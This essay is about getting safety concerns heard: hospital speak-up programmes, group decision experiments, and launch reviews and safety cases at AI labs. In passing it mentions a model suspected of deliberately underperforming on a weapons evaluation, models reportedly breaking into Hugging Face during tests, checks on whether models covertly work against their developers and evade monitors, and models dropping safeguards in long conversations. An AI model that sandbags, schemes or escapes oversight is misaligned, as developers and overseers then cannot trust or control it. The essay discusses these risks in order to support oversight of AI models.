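Researchers who study failing software projects use the term "deaf effect" for cases where the person in charge doesn't take in, ignores or dismisses a report of bad news, and the project carries on. The term doesn't cover a manager who examines a warning and rejects it for a good reason, but the person who gave the warning can't tell the difference unless she hears the reason.

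The captain of Flight 173 didn't grasp what the fuel figure meant, so clearer wording might have helped him. Thiokol's managers understood what their engineers were afraid of and overrode them. Those engineers had already been clear, and they needed someone with authority to insist on an answer. Case histories like these can't show how common the deaf effect is. A lab that counts only how many concerns people raise will miss it, because it will count ignored warnings as successes.

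In her research on England's National Health Service, Mary Dixon-Woods distinguished two kinds of leader. Problem-sensing leaders look for weaknesses, using informal sources such as staff complaints as well as official figures. Comfort-seeking leaders look for reassurance that all is well and may treat critics as troublemakers.

In a launch meeting, a comfort-seeking lead asks, "Did everything pass?" and a problem-sensing one asks, "Which result do you trust least?" The same person may ask the second question in a quiet week and the first on the night before a release. The labels are also easy to misapply in hindsight, since a leader who hears no bad news may have had a good year. A fairer test is to ask leaders what they last learned by looking for problems themselves.

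### Five steps for the person who hears a concern

Nobody seems to have tested the procedure below as a whole, and most of the support for each step is indirect.

The listener should start by restating the concern, including the harm that the speaker fears. If the obstetricians in the simulations by Taylor and colleagues had asked "Are you telling me to stop?", they might have caught some of the hints they missed. Dufresne's findings on criticism in debriefings, which O'Donovan and McAuliffe review, are a reason to restate before passing judgement. The listener should not soften the concern, because "You'd like more testing" is easier to refuse than "you think this model could help someone make a weapon".

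Then the listener should name one owner, who will find out whether the concern is right. Work on the voice bystander effect suggests that when several people know about a problem, each can wait for someone else to act. The owner needs time for the job and shouldn't be the author of the work being questioned. Making the speaker the owner by default is a tempting mistake. If each doubt means two days of extra work for the person who raises it, people will raise fewer doubts.

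A person who raises a concern should be given a date for the answer, and that date must fall before the decision that the concern could change. The support for this is mostly reasoning and examples of failure, such as Roger Boisjoly, who was still waiting for O-ring data three months after he began asking for it. Setting a date can also become a way of putting someone off, so if the answer is late, the decision should be delayed too, or a named person should decide to go ahead without the answer.

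When the owner finishes, the listener should report the outcome and the specific reasons for it, not a general assurance such as "We take safety seriously." Sherf and colleagues found that people speak up more when they believe it has an effect, and explaining a refusal at least shows that somebody considered the concern. If a reason is confidential, the listener should say so rather than invent another. Colleagues who shared the concern should also hear the answer, or they may assume that nothing happened.

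The listener should also thank the speaker, even if the concern turns out to be wrong. In the earlier example of speculative worries, a manager who thanked people only when a check confirmed their worry would thank about one in 83. Nembhard and Edmondson's argument about appreciation supports this step, but thanks without any of the earlier steps would be worse than nothing, because staff would soon recognise it as a polite way to end the conversation. Thanking people for something specific, such as raising the matter early, works better.

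### An evaluator who turns out to be wrong

Suppose a lab asks each new model 200 questions about making chemical weapons. The previous model answered 62 correctly and the new one answers 18. Most of the team is pleased. Mina, a first-year evaluator, suspects the new model recognises the test and is answering badly on purpose. On Monday she tells her lead, who must present the result at a launch review on Friday.

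| Step | What the lead does | What would discourage the next person |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | "You think it may know more than it shows, so we'd release it with too few safeguards. Is that right?" | "So you're saying our test is broken." |
| Name an owner | Gives Ravi, who didn't write the test, two days to check | "Good point. Can you look into it?" |
| Set a date | Asks for an answer by noon on Thursday | "Let's revisit this after the launch." |
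| Report the outcome | Explains the result to Mina, then to the team | Marks her ticket "resolved" |
| Thank her | "Nobody could explain that drop, and you asked in time for us to find out." | "Well, that's one less thing to panic about." |

Ravi rewrites the questions to look like ordinary coursework, and the model gets 20 right. If it had been hiding what the previous model knew and the new wording had fooled it, the score should have been much closer to 62. The difference between 18 and 20 is well within chance. He also learns that the training team had removed many chemistry papers from the data, which explains the drop.

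The lead should report that the model might have recognised the rewritten questions too, which weakens the check. The missing papers are still a good explanation, so the matter can stay closed, but saying confidently that "there was nothing in it" would overstate what Ravi found. The two days of checking also gave the lab a set of disguised questions to use on its next model.

If Mina comes back a month later with the same suspicion about another model, the lead can reasonably ask what is new. Thanking her the first time doesn't oblige anyone to repeat the check indefinitely, but it does oblige the lead to make sure nobody calls her an alarmist in her next appraisal.

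## Running a speak-up programme across a whole organisation

Mina's lead knew how to respond to her doubt, but other managers may not. A company of 4,000 people may have 400 managers, and if one in ten responds badly, 40 teams need somewhere else to take a concern. Hospitals in the United States, Australia and England have set up organisation-wide programmes to give staff another way to raise concerns.

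### A quiet word from a colleague

Vanderbilt University Medical Center developed the model that other hospitals have copied most widely. It deals with how staff treat each other, which affects safety because people who expect to be humiliated hold back warnings.

*Evaluation of a culture change program to reduce unprofessional behaviours* (Westbrook, Urwin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programme in which patients and staff report unprofessional behaviour through separate systems. A trained colleague then tells the person about the report informally and leaves them to reflect on it. If reports continue, the person is shown how their total compares with their peers' totals. If that doesn't work, their leaders draw up a plan to support them, using discipline only as a last resort.

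In a study of three large US hospitals, 71% of people who got this kind of feedback were not reported again in the following year, but most of them might not have been reported anyway. Someone who is reported at random, on average once every three years, has a 72% chance of a year without reports, with or without feedback. Reports can also stop because colleagues decide that reporting is pointless.

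Another study covered 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons. Patients had more complications after surgery if co-workers had filed more reports about their surgeon's manner. Rudeness may have kept the team from warning the surgeon, or the surgeons with the most difficult cases may also have had the most strained teams. Either way, complaints about a person's manner can be an early sign of a safety problem, although the study doesn't show that talking to the surgeon reduces complications.

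Complaints also have to reach the same place before anyone can see a pattern. *Implementation of an Online Reporting System to Identify Unprofessional Behaviors and Mistreatment* describes a similar scheme at an American teaching hospital. In its first year, a student, a resident and a postdoctoral trainee could each report the same bully without anyone connecting the reports, and nurses' reports were in different systems. Managers began meeting monthly to compare notes, and the hospital later put the data in one searchable database. In an AI company, an engineer might complain to human resources, an evaluator to the safety team and a contractor to her agency, all about the same research lead.

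### Ethos before and after

St Vincent's Health Australia adapted the Vanderbilt model in 2017 and introduced it at eight hospitals under the name Ethos. The programme trains staff to challenge colleagues on the spot. Those who feel unable to do that, or to talk to their supervisor, can send an anonymous message online. According to *Co-worker unprofessional behaviour and patient safety risks*, the messages are separate from formal complaints and were not meant to replace conversations between staff.

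A small trained team sorts the messages. Peer messengers deliver criticism, called "feedback for reflection", and supervisors pass on praise, called "feedback for recognition". Reports of serious misconduct, such as assault, go to human resources. If several messages describe the same person, the hospital may check on that person's welfare, draw up a plan or begin disciplinary procedures.

Of 2,504 messages that researchers analysed, 47.7% were praise. Nurses sent 20.1 messages per 100 staff, and non-clinical staff sent only 5.1.

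Westbrook and colleagues surveyed five of the hospitals in 2018, before Ethos began, and again two and a half to three years after it started. They asked about 26 kinds of bad behaviour, 21 of which they classed as incivility or bullying.

| Experience in the previous 12 months | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No incivility or bullying | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| At least one kind of incivility or bullying every week | 41.7% | 35.5% |
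| An extreme behaviour, such as assault or a threat of violence | 14.6% | 10.0% |

On seven of 11 survey items, staff also became more positive about speaking up, and more of them said they had the skills to do it. But the researchers didn't measure whether staff raised more safety concerns or whether patients did better.

The study had no comparison group, and the pandemic fell between the two surveys. The researchers argue that the pandemic should have made behaviour worse, since other studies found more incivility at the time. But it may have let some office staff work from home, away from rude colleagues, and management and administrative staff were among those who reported the largest improvements.

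The response rate fell from 30.7% to 17.0%, which could make incivility appear to fall when it had not. For example, 35% of staff might have experienced weekly incivility in both years. If 37% of them and 28% of other staff answered the first survey, and 17% of both groups answered the second, the share of respondents reporting it would drop from about 42% to 35%.

The odds of incivility fell by 45% at one large private hospital and by 21% to 26% at the other four, but the fall was clearly more than chance only at the two largest hospitals. Two of the smaller hospitals had also used Ethos for less time. The study was too small to show whether the programme worked better in some places than in others. Doctors' experience hardly changed, but only 75 of them answered the second survey, compared with 302 in the first.

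Few people seem to have received criticism through Ethos. About 110 respondents to the second survey had received a message, and about 32 of those had received a critical one. If Ethos improved behaviour, it probably did so mainly through the training, the praise and the knowledge that colleagues could now report each other. Critical messages made up 52% of the messages sent but only 29% of the messages respondents received. Some critical messages may never have been delivered, and people who had been criticised may have been less willing to fill in the survey.

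Among staff who had heard of Ethos, 30% thought it effective, 26% did not and 37% weren't sure. A company adopting a similar programme should expect many staff to remain undecided years later.

### Who trusts the reporting system

In *Speaking up as an extension of socio-cultural dynamics in hospital settings*, Pavithra, Mannion and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers that 4,851 staff at seven hospitals gave to the survey before Ethos began. Managers were more confident than other staff that they could speak up. Junior doctors, new nurses and laboratory scientists were among those most likely to think that speaking up would harm their careers, and the scientists were also among the least likely to expect support from their peers.

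In most age groups, people who had worked longer at the same hospital were less comfortable speaking up. Men felt more able to speak up than women. People who had never experienced or seen bad behaviour were more comfortable speaking up than those who had, even when both groups said they had the skills. That supports Vanderbilt's focus on conduct, though the researchers compared simple percentages and didn't separate the effects of age, sex and job.

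Written comments from 1,479 people explain some of the distrust. One person said staff couldn't report a colleague who also led the culture programme or the department. A cleaner said colleagues could complain about him or her online, but many support staff couldn't reply because they struggled with English or computers. Another employee said a senior executive had told them to stop recording unsafe workloads. Some staff also used reports against each other in personal quarrels, which gives everyone else a reason to doubt true reports.

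People with a grievance are more likely to write a comment, so these remarks can't show how common each problem was. They also date from before Ethos and describe the suspicion that a new programme has to overcome.

### England's guardians

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced Freedom to Speak Up Guardians as a result of Sir Robert Francis's 2015 review of how it treated staff who raised concerns. Staff can approach a guardian in confidence if they can't go to their manager or have already tried. The guardian listens, helps them get a timely response from the organisation and makes sure they hear the outcome. Guardians also look for what stops other staff from speaking up. The organisation's managers still decide what to do about the concern.

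The *Annual Report April 2025* of the National Guardian's Office (2026), which trained and supported guardians, shows that their number grew from 200 in 2017 to 1,519 by March 2026. The first 200 all worked in NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, while the 1,519 served 820 organisations. Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25, partly because there were more guardians. Cases then levelled off, with 18,113 in the first half of 2025/26.

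In that half-year, 74% of the people who gave feedback said they would speak up again. But only 29% of cases produced feedback, and people who had a bad experience may have been less inclined to give it. In 2.6% of cases, staff said they had suffered for speaking up.

The NHS Staff Survey's combined score for speaking up fell from 6.45 to 6.37 out of 10 in 2025, a five-year low.

| Type of concern | Feel safe raising it | Confident the organisation would act |
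|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

A confidential guardian can do more about the first column than the second, which depends on managers. The fall doesn't prove that guardians have failed, since the score might have been lower without them. This is hard to test because the NHS's standard contract requires the role, so there is no similar group of trusts without guardians for comparison.

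### Why the national office closed

In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies recommended that NHS organisations take over the National Guardian's Office's responsibilities, and that NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, take on the related national work. The aim was to simplify the system and bring staff-voice work together. The government adopted the recommendation in its 10 Year Health Plan. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, quoted the plan's statement that "the distinct role of the guardian will no longer be required", which could easily have alarmed local guardians. But in August the National Guardian's Office reported that local guardians would stay in the standard contract for 2026/27.

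The office closed on 30 June 2026. According to *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England now supports guardians and provides their basic training, while employers are responsible for further training and for submitting data about cases. The office's reviews of particular organisations and groups of staff have ended. Many of those consulted felt the reviews hadn't had the intended impact. Some feared that guardians would be reluctant to seek advice from a regulator. NHS England says it will keep its support for guardians separate from its work on whistleblowers' disclosures.

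In September 2026, a public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall reported on the case of Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted over harm to babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital. According to *The Thirlwall Report*, a summary published by Mondaq, the inquiry recommended that the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman take over the closed office's functions, with greater powers to investigate whistleblowing complaints. The government said it would consider the whole report before responding in full.

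### Manners, safety and the power to act

Guardians handle more cases about conduct than about patient safety. In the first half of 2025/26, 41.6% of cases involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour and 17.0% involved patient safety or quality. One case can involve both. The patient safety and quality cases still numbered 3,083, or about 17 a day, so staff do use guardians to report risks to patients.

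Conduct complaints can delay safety concerns when a guardian has only a few hours to handle both. The National Guardian's Office took 184 support calls from guardians in 2025/26, and 37% were from guardians who needed help in their role, often because leaders gave them little support or too little protected time. A guardian with one day a week could easily spend it on a long dispute between two colleagues while a short note about a faulty alarm waits. A lab should therefore put safety concerns in a separate queue with its own deadline. Whoever sorts the messages should also check whether the conduct described in each complaint has kept anyone from raising a safety problem.

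The Letby case shows why a guardian needs some power as well as time. Consultants at the hospital repeatedly raised credible concerns, but managers' worries about the hospital's reputation contributed to a long delay before anyone contacted the police in May 2017. When the hospital finally entered the problem in its risk register, it scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients. The board did not routinely receive information about baby deaths. The doctors had already spoken up, so a guardian who could only pass their concerns to the same managers would have added little.

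Peer messengers have the same weakness. A colleague who tells a research lead that he humiliated someone in a meeting may embarrass him enough that he stops, but can't order him to repeat a test. A company should never handle a warning about a model as "feedback for reflection", because the recipient could then choose not to act on it.

### What an AI company could copy

A company of several thousand people could appoint a few full-time guardians who report to a board committee and have no role in research or product launches. They would need the right to an answer by a fixed date and permission to take unanswered concerns directly to the committee. Neither power is a tested feature of the English scheme, but both address weaknesses that the NHS and the Thirlwall Inquiry found.

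Guardians in a lab would also need clearance to hear about unreleased models, because an evaluator can't explain a worrying result without describing the model. The company should confirm in writing that telling a guardian is not a leak. Events like OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information would make staff ask whether it is.

The Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust uses 16 trained volunteers, called champions, to help its 17,000 staff reach the guardians. The champions come from clinical, administrative and facilities teams. The trust says that doctors now speak up more often and that porters have raised concerns nobody had heard before, although it gives no figures. At the same ratio, a company of 4,000 would have only four champions. A lab of that size would do better with 20 or more, including people in data centres, on night shifts and among contractors.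 In a review of temporary NHS workers, about 60% felt they had no voice, and some feared losing future shifts if they spoke up.

Having peers give staff feedback on their conduct, including praise, is also worth copying. Staff should be able to send reports about the people who run the programme to someone outside it. People who can't use the online form, or don't trust it, should be able to report by phone or in person.

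According to *Whistleblowing* (Howard Kennedy, 2026), the UK government is consulting until 8 January 2027 on requiring private employers with 50 or more staff to have effective whistleblowing procedures. It is also asking whether the law should specifically protect people who disclose risks from AI.

### What it would cost in staff time

Westbrook and colleagues don't say what Ethos cost. The estimate below is illustrative, for a company of 4,000 people who each work 1,700 hours a year. The number of messages is based on the Ethos rate of 14.1 per 100 staff, which may cover more than one year. The other figures are guesses.

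| Item | Assumption | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Training for everyone | 4,000 people × 2 hours | 8,000 |
| Extra training in receiving concerns | 400 managers × 4 hours | 1,600 |
| Guardians | 3 full-time posts | 5,100 |
| Training peer messengers | 40 people × 8 hours | 320 |
| Handling messages | 560 × 1 hour to sort, 280 × 2 hours to deliver | 1,120 |
| Checking safety concerns | 100 concerns × 16 hours | 1,600 |
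| Surveys | 4,000 people × 15 minutes, twice | 2,000 |
| Total | | 19,740 |

That equals nearly 12 full-time staff, or about five hours per employee. At $200 an hour, it costs about $4 million. If a half-hour refresher replaces the initial staff and manager training in the second year, the total falls to about 12,100 hours.

The time needed to check safety concerns is the least certain item in the table. The 16-hour estimate comes from the two days Ravi spent on Mina's doubt, and many questions about a model would take longer. At 80 hours each, the checks would take 8,000 hours and bring the first-year total to about 26,000. Checks are also the easiest item to cut, because nobody notices a check that didn't happen. A company that cut them and kept everything else would spend about 18,000 hours on a programme that collected warnings without checking them.

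### Building the evaluation in from the start

We don't know what would have happened without the Vanderbilt, Ethos and guardian programmes. A company can find out what difference its own programme makes by introducing it in stages. It should survey all staff before announcing anything, choose at random which teams get the training and peer messages first, and survey everyone again before the remaining teams start.

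It matters whether the company randomises whole divisions or smaller teams, because people who work together tend to give similar answers. The effective number of answers is

answers received / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC),

where m is the number of answers per group and ICC is the intraclass correlation that Edmondson calculated for her teams. Suppose that 60% of the 4,000 staff reply and the ICC is 0.05. With 20 divisions of 200 people, the 2,400 replies are worth about 345 independent ones. With 200 teams of 20, they are worth about 1,550.

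Suppose also that 25% of staff have recently withheld a concern, as in the Swiss psychiatric hospitals. The company would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 12 percentage points if it randomised divisions, or about six if it randomised teams. But teams talk to each other, so some of the benefit would spread to teams still waiting for the programme, making the programme look less effective than it is.

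Guardians are harder to test this way, because it would be wrong to refuse help to someone whose team hasn't started yet. The company can instead record how long each concern waited for an answer, whether the answer came before the decision it could have affected, and what changed as a result. It should report this information separately for safety and conduct concerns, and for each site.

The company should also find out what happens to people who speak up. An outside researcher could compare their appraisals, pay and departures over the next two years with those of similar colleagues who hadn't raised a concern. Only the researcher should see the names. If people who went to a guardian do noticeably worse, the company should find out why before it encourages more staff to do the same.

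## Running a launch decision so that doubts are heard

Even when a company trains its staff, appoints guardians and checks every concern, doubts can still go unheard in the meeting where executives decide whether to release a model.

Often somebody has announced a launch date before the meeting starts, so reviewers ask whether a doubt is serious enough to miss the date instead of whether the model is ready. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from this exchange, but the claim that no extra protections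 followed comes only from the employees, and nobody knows whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

The most senior person also tends to speak first. If a vice-president opens with "I think we're in good shape", an evaluator who disagrees has to both make her case and contradict a superior. If she objects anyway, somebody will probably ask her for proof, as NASA did with Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch.

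### Why a group can miss what its members know

A release meeting should combine what different people know, but experiments show that groups are bad at this. In a "hidden profile" experiment, each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and only the full set points to the best choice. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first one in 1985. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose correctly, but only 18% did when the facts were split.

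In a later version, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006).

| Candidate | All the facts | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D (each) | 4 good points, 6 bad | 4 good points, 2 bad |
| C, the best choice | 7 good points, 3 bad | 3 good points, 3 bad |

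Every student knew all the good points about A, B and D, but each knew a different two of the bad ones. The same thing can easily happen in a launch decision. Suppose a slide deck shows all the reviewers four good test results, while the red-teamer (who attacks the model to find its weaknesses), the engineer and the evaluator each know of two problems the others haven't heard about. Each of them sees four reasons to launch and two to wait, although together they know six reasons to wait.

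All 19 groups that had the full facts chose C. Among the other groups, the result depended on whether members disagreed before the discussion.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One unanimous group picked its pilot without mentioning any facts.

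Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong at first, but it raised the share of groups that chose correctly only from 7% to 26%, and that gain was barely statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. The 62% may also overstate the effect of having one supporter of C, because the researchers couldn't assign that role entirely at random, and a student who chose C from partial facts may simply have been good at the task. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly the best, while a launch committee doesn't know whether one option is clearly best.

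Longer meetings may not help doubts get heard. The British Psychological Society describes a pooled analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch of 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups spent most of their time on what everybody already knew, and the ones that talked more tended to share less of what only one member knew.

### Six steps for the meeting

Before anyone discusses the launch, each reviewer should privately write down an estimate of the chance of a serious failure and the main fact behind it. The organiser has to define "serious failure" first, or the estimates won't be comparable. The fact matters as much as the estimate because groups tend to bargain over the preferences people arrive with instead of discussing the evidence. The chair should therefore circulate the facts first, then the spread of estimates without names. The hidden-profile experiments support this procedure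 only indirectly, and all of them took place in laboratories.

The most junior reviewers should then speak first and the most senior last. This advice is also an inference. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, told Behavioral Scientist in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that one person who challenges a majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. An early objection from a junior reviewer could therefore make later ones easier. But speaking first can frighten new hires, so they should be able to read out what they have already written.

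The third step is a pre-mortem. The chair says, "It's six months from now, and this launch has gone badly. Write down why." Everyone writes alone for a few minutes, and the chair collects one reason at a time from each person. A pre-mortem makes finding fault part of the job, so nobody has to look disloyal. People also don't need proof to give a reason, which should suit speculative concerns. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies* recommends ten-minute pre-mortems, but a consultancy's advice doesn't show that they work, and nobody seems to have tested whether they make risky launches safer. Describing an unlikely disaster vividly could also make it feel likely. The group should pick the two or three reasons that somebody can check and name an owner for each.

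The fourth step is to name a dissenter, and the experiments on this step are more informative. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how Nemeth tested whether it matters that a dissenter is sincere. Each participant had to decide how much compensation someone should receive, and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written. In some cases one of these people disagreed sincerely, and in others the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical.

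*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, a devil's advocate seemed to make people bolster their original view. In the paper's own experiment, sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position. Nemeth thinks this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending, since she won't change her mind.

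Devil's advocates can still help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which assigned dissent improved group decisions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of assigned dissent in 25 laboratory groups (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer. A sensible chair would check the private estimates for someone who is really worried and give her ten minutes to make her case, appointing a devil's advocate only if nobody is.

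In the fifth step, weeks earlier, the lab writes down which results will stop the launch. Once people have seen a score of 41%, they can keep arguing about whether it is bad, but it is harder to dispute a 30% limit that they signed in advance. No experiment on release meetings seems to have tested this. Airline crews sometimes continued outside their limits, so the rule should also say who stops the launch. The rule can't cover a danger that nobody foresaw, so discussion should continue even when every criterion is met.

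Finally, someone should record each objection, its answer, and the name of whoever accepted that answer. If such a record had accompanied the recommendation to launch Challenger, the officials who made the final decision would have known about the dissent. But a record could make people cautious if they expect lawyers or their next manager to read it, so objectors should be able to leave their names out.

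### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Even a well-run meeting will favour launching if the objectors have to prove danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to launch. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A doubter then only has to show that one part of the argument doesn't hold.

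OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes them harder to write rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power.

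卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (roughly, "OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines") describes a process in which a colleague from the team would write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The people training the model would have to answer the report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

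The dissent report is the most promising part for getting doubts heard, because it produces a written objection that somebody must answer. Nemeth's results suggest that the lab should ask a colleague who has real doubts to write it. The vetoes are weaker than they look. If three leaders each had an independent 40% chance of spotting a bad case, at least one would spot it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). But they would all read the same documents, and if they all missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 40%. The senior people who hold the vetoes are also responsible for the schedule.

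A safety case has a weakness of its own, which is that its writers want the run to continue and can fill a hundred pages with supporting evidence. Outside assessors could help. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that four organisations agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI and complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers:

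- Training didn't give the models a reason to do so.
- Demanding tests don't bring such behaviour out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Someone who can't prove that a model is deceptive may still be able to show that one of these claims is unsupported. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

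The September guidelines covered only this stage of training, not release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had since introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company's safety advisory group "may" review these decisions, but this wording does not require it to.

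Two weeks later, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reported a wider proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set capability threshold, but they didn't say who would enforce the requirement.

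A safety case also depends on people who are willing to criticise it. Jasmine Wang, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed on 1 October, had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns; Financial Express reproduces the reply in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

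### Twelve reviewers, nine at 1% and three at 15%

Suppose twelve reviewers privately estimate the chance that a new model will cause a serious failure within six months. Nine write 1% and three write 15%. The lab has decided in advance to launch only if the chance is below 2%.

The launch could go ahead based on the median estimate, 1%, but not based on the mean, (9 × 1 + 3 × 15) / 12 = 4.5%. Neither figure should settle the matter, because the median would still be 1% if the three people who wrote 15% had written 90%, and nobody in the room believes 4.5%.

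The chair should ask what the three know. They may mean something different by "serious failure", in which case everyone should agree on a definition and estimate again. They may have discussed the model over lunch, so that their three estimates reflect one opinion. Here, each of them has seen the model drop its safeguards late in a long conversation, while the nine have seen only the results of short tests. The chair has the transcripts read out. The nine think the failures were flukes.

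The disagreement is now specific enough to test. Suppose all twelve accept that a real weakness would bring a 20% chance of serious failure, and that there is almost no risk without one. The three then think the weakness is 75% likely to be real (0.75 × 20% = 15%), and the nine think it 5% likely. A two-day test would find a real weakness 90% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If the test is clean, the three should lower their 75% to

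(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 25%,

and their estimate of a serious failure to 5%.

| | The three | The nine |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 15% | 1% |
| After a test that finds the weakness | 19% | 6% |
| After one clean test | 5% | 0.1% |
| After a second clean test of a different design | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

If the test finds the weakness, all twelve are above the limit, which settles the argument. The three need two clean tests, and the second needs a different design because a repeat of the first could miss the same weakness.

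A high estimate should trigger a check like this, but it shouldn't be an automatic veto. If each of twelve careful reviewers had an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating a safe model's risk, at least one would do so in 46% of launches. Reviewers who knew that a single high estimate could stop a release might also exaggerate, or face pressure to lower their estimates.

The record should start with the same objection whatever happens next: "The model may drop its safeguards in long conversations (three reviewers, 15%)."

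| | Launch proceeds | Launch delayed | Launch stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the objection | Two different tests found no weakness | One test was clean, and the second needs four more days | The first test found the weakness |
| Estimates now | All twelve below 2% | Three at 5%, nine at 0.1% | Three at 19%, nine at 6% |
| Decision | The head of research approves the release | The head of research moves the date until the second result arrives | The chair halts the launch under the 2% rule |
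| What would reopen it | A user reports the same fault | The second result | A fix that passes both tests |

An executive might instead launch after one clean test, while the three still estimate 5%. The record should then give her name and her reason for overruling them, and the three should see the record before the release. Six months without a problem wouldn't show that they were wrong.
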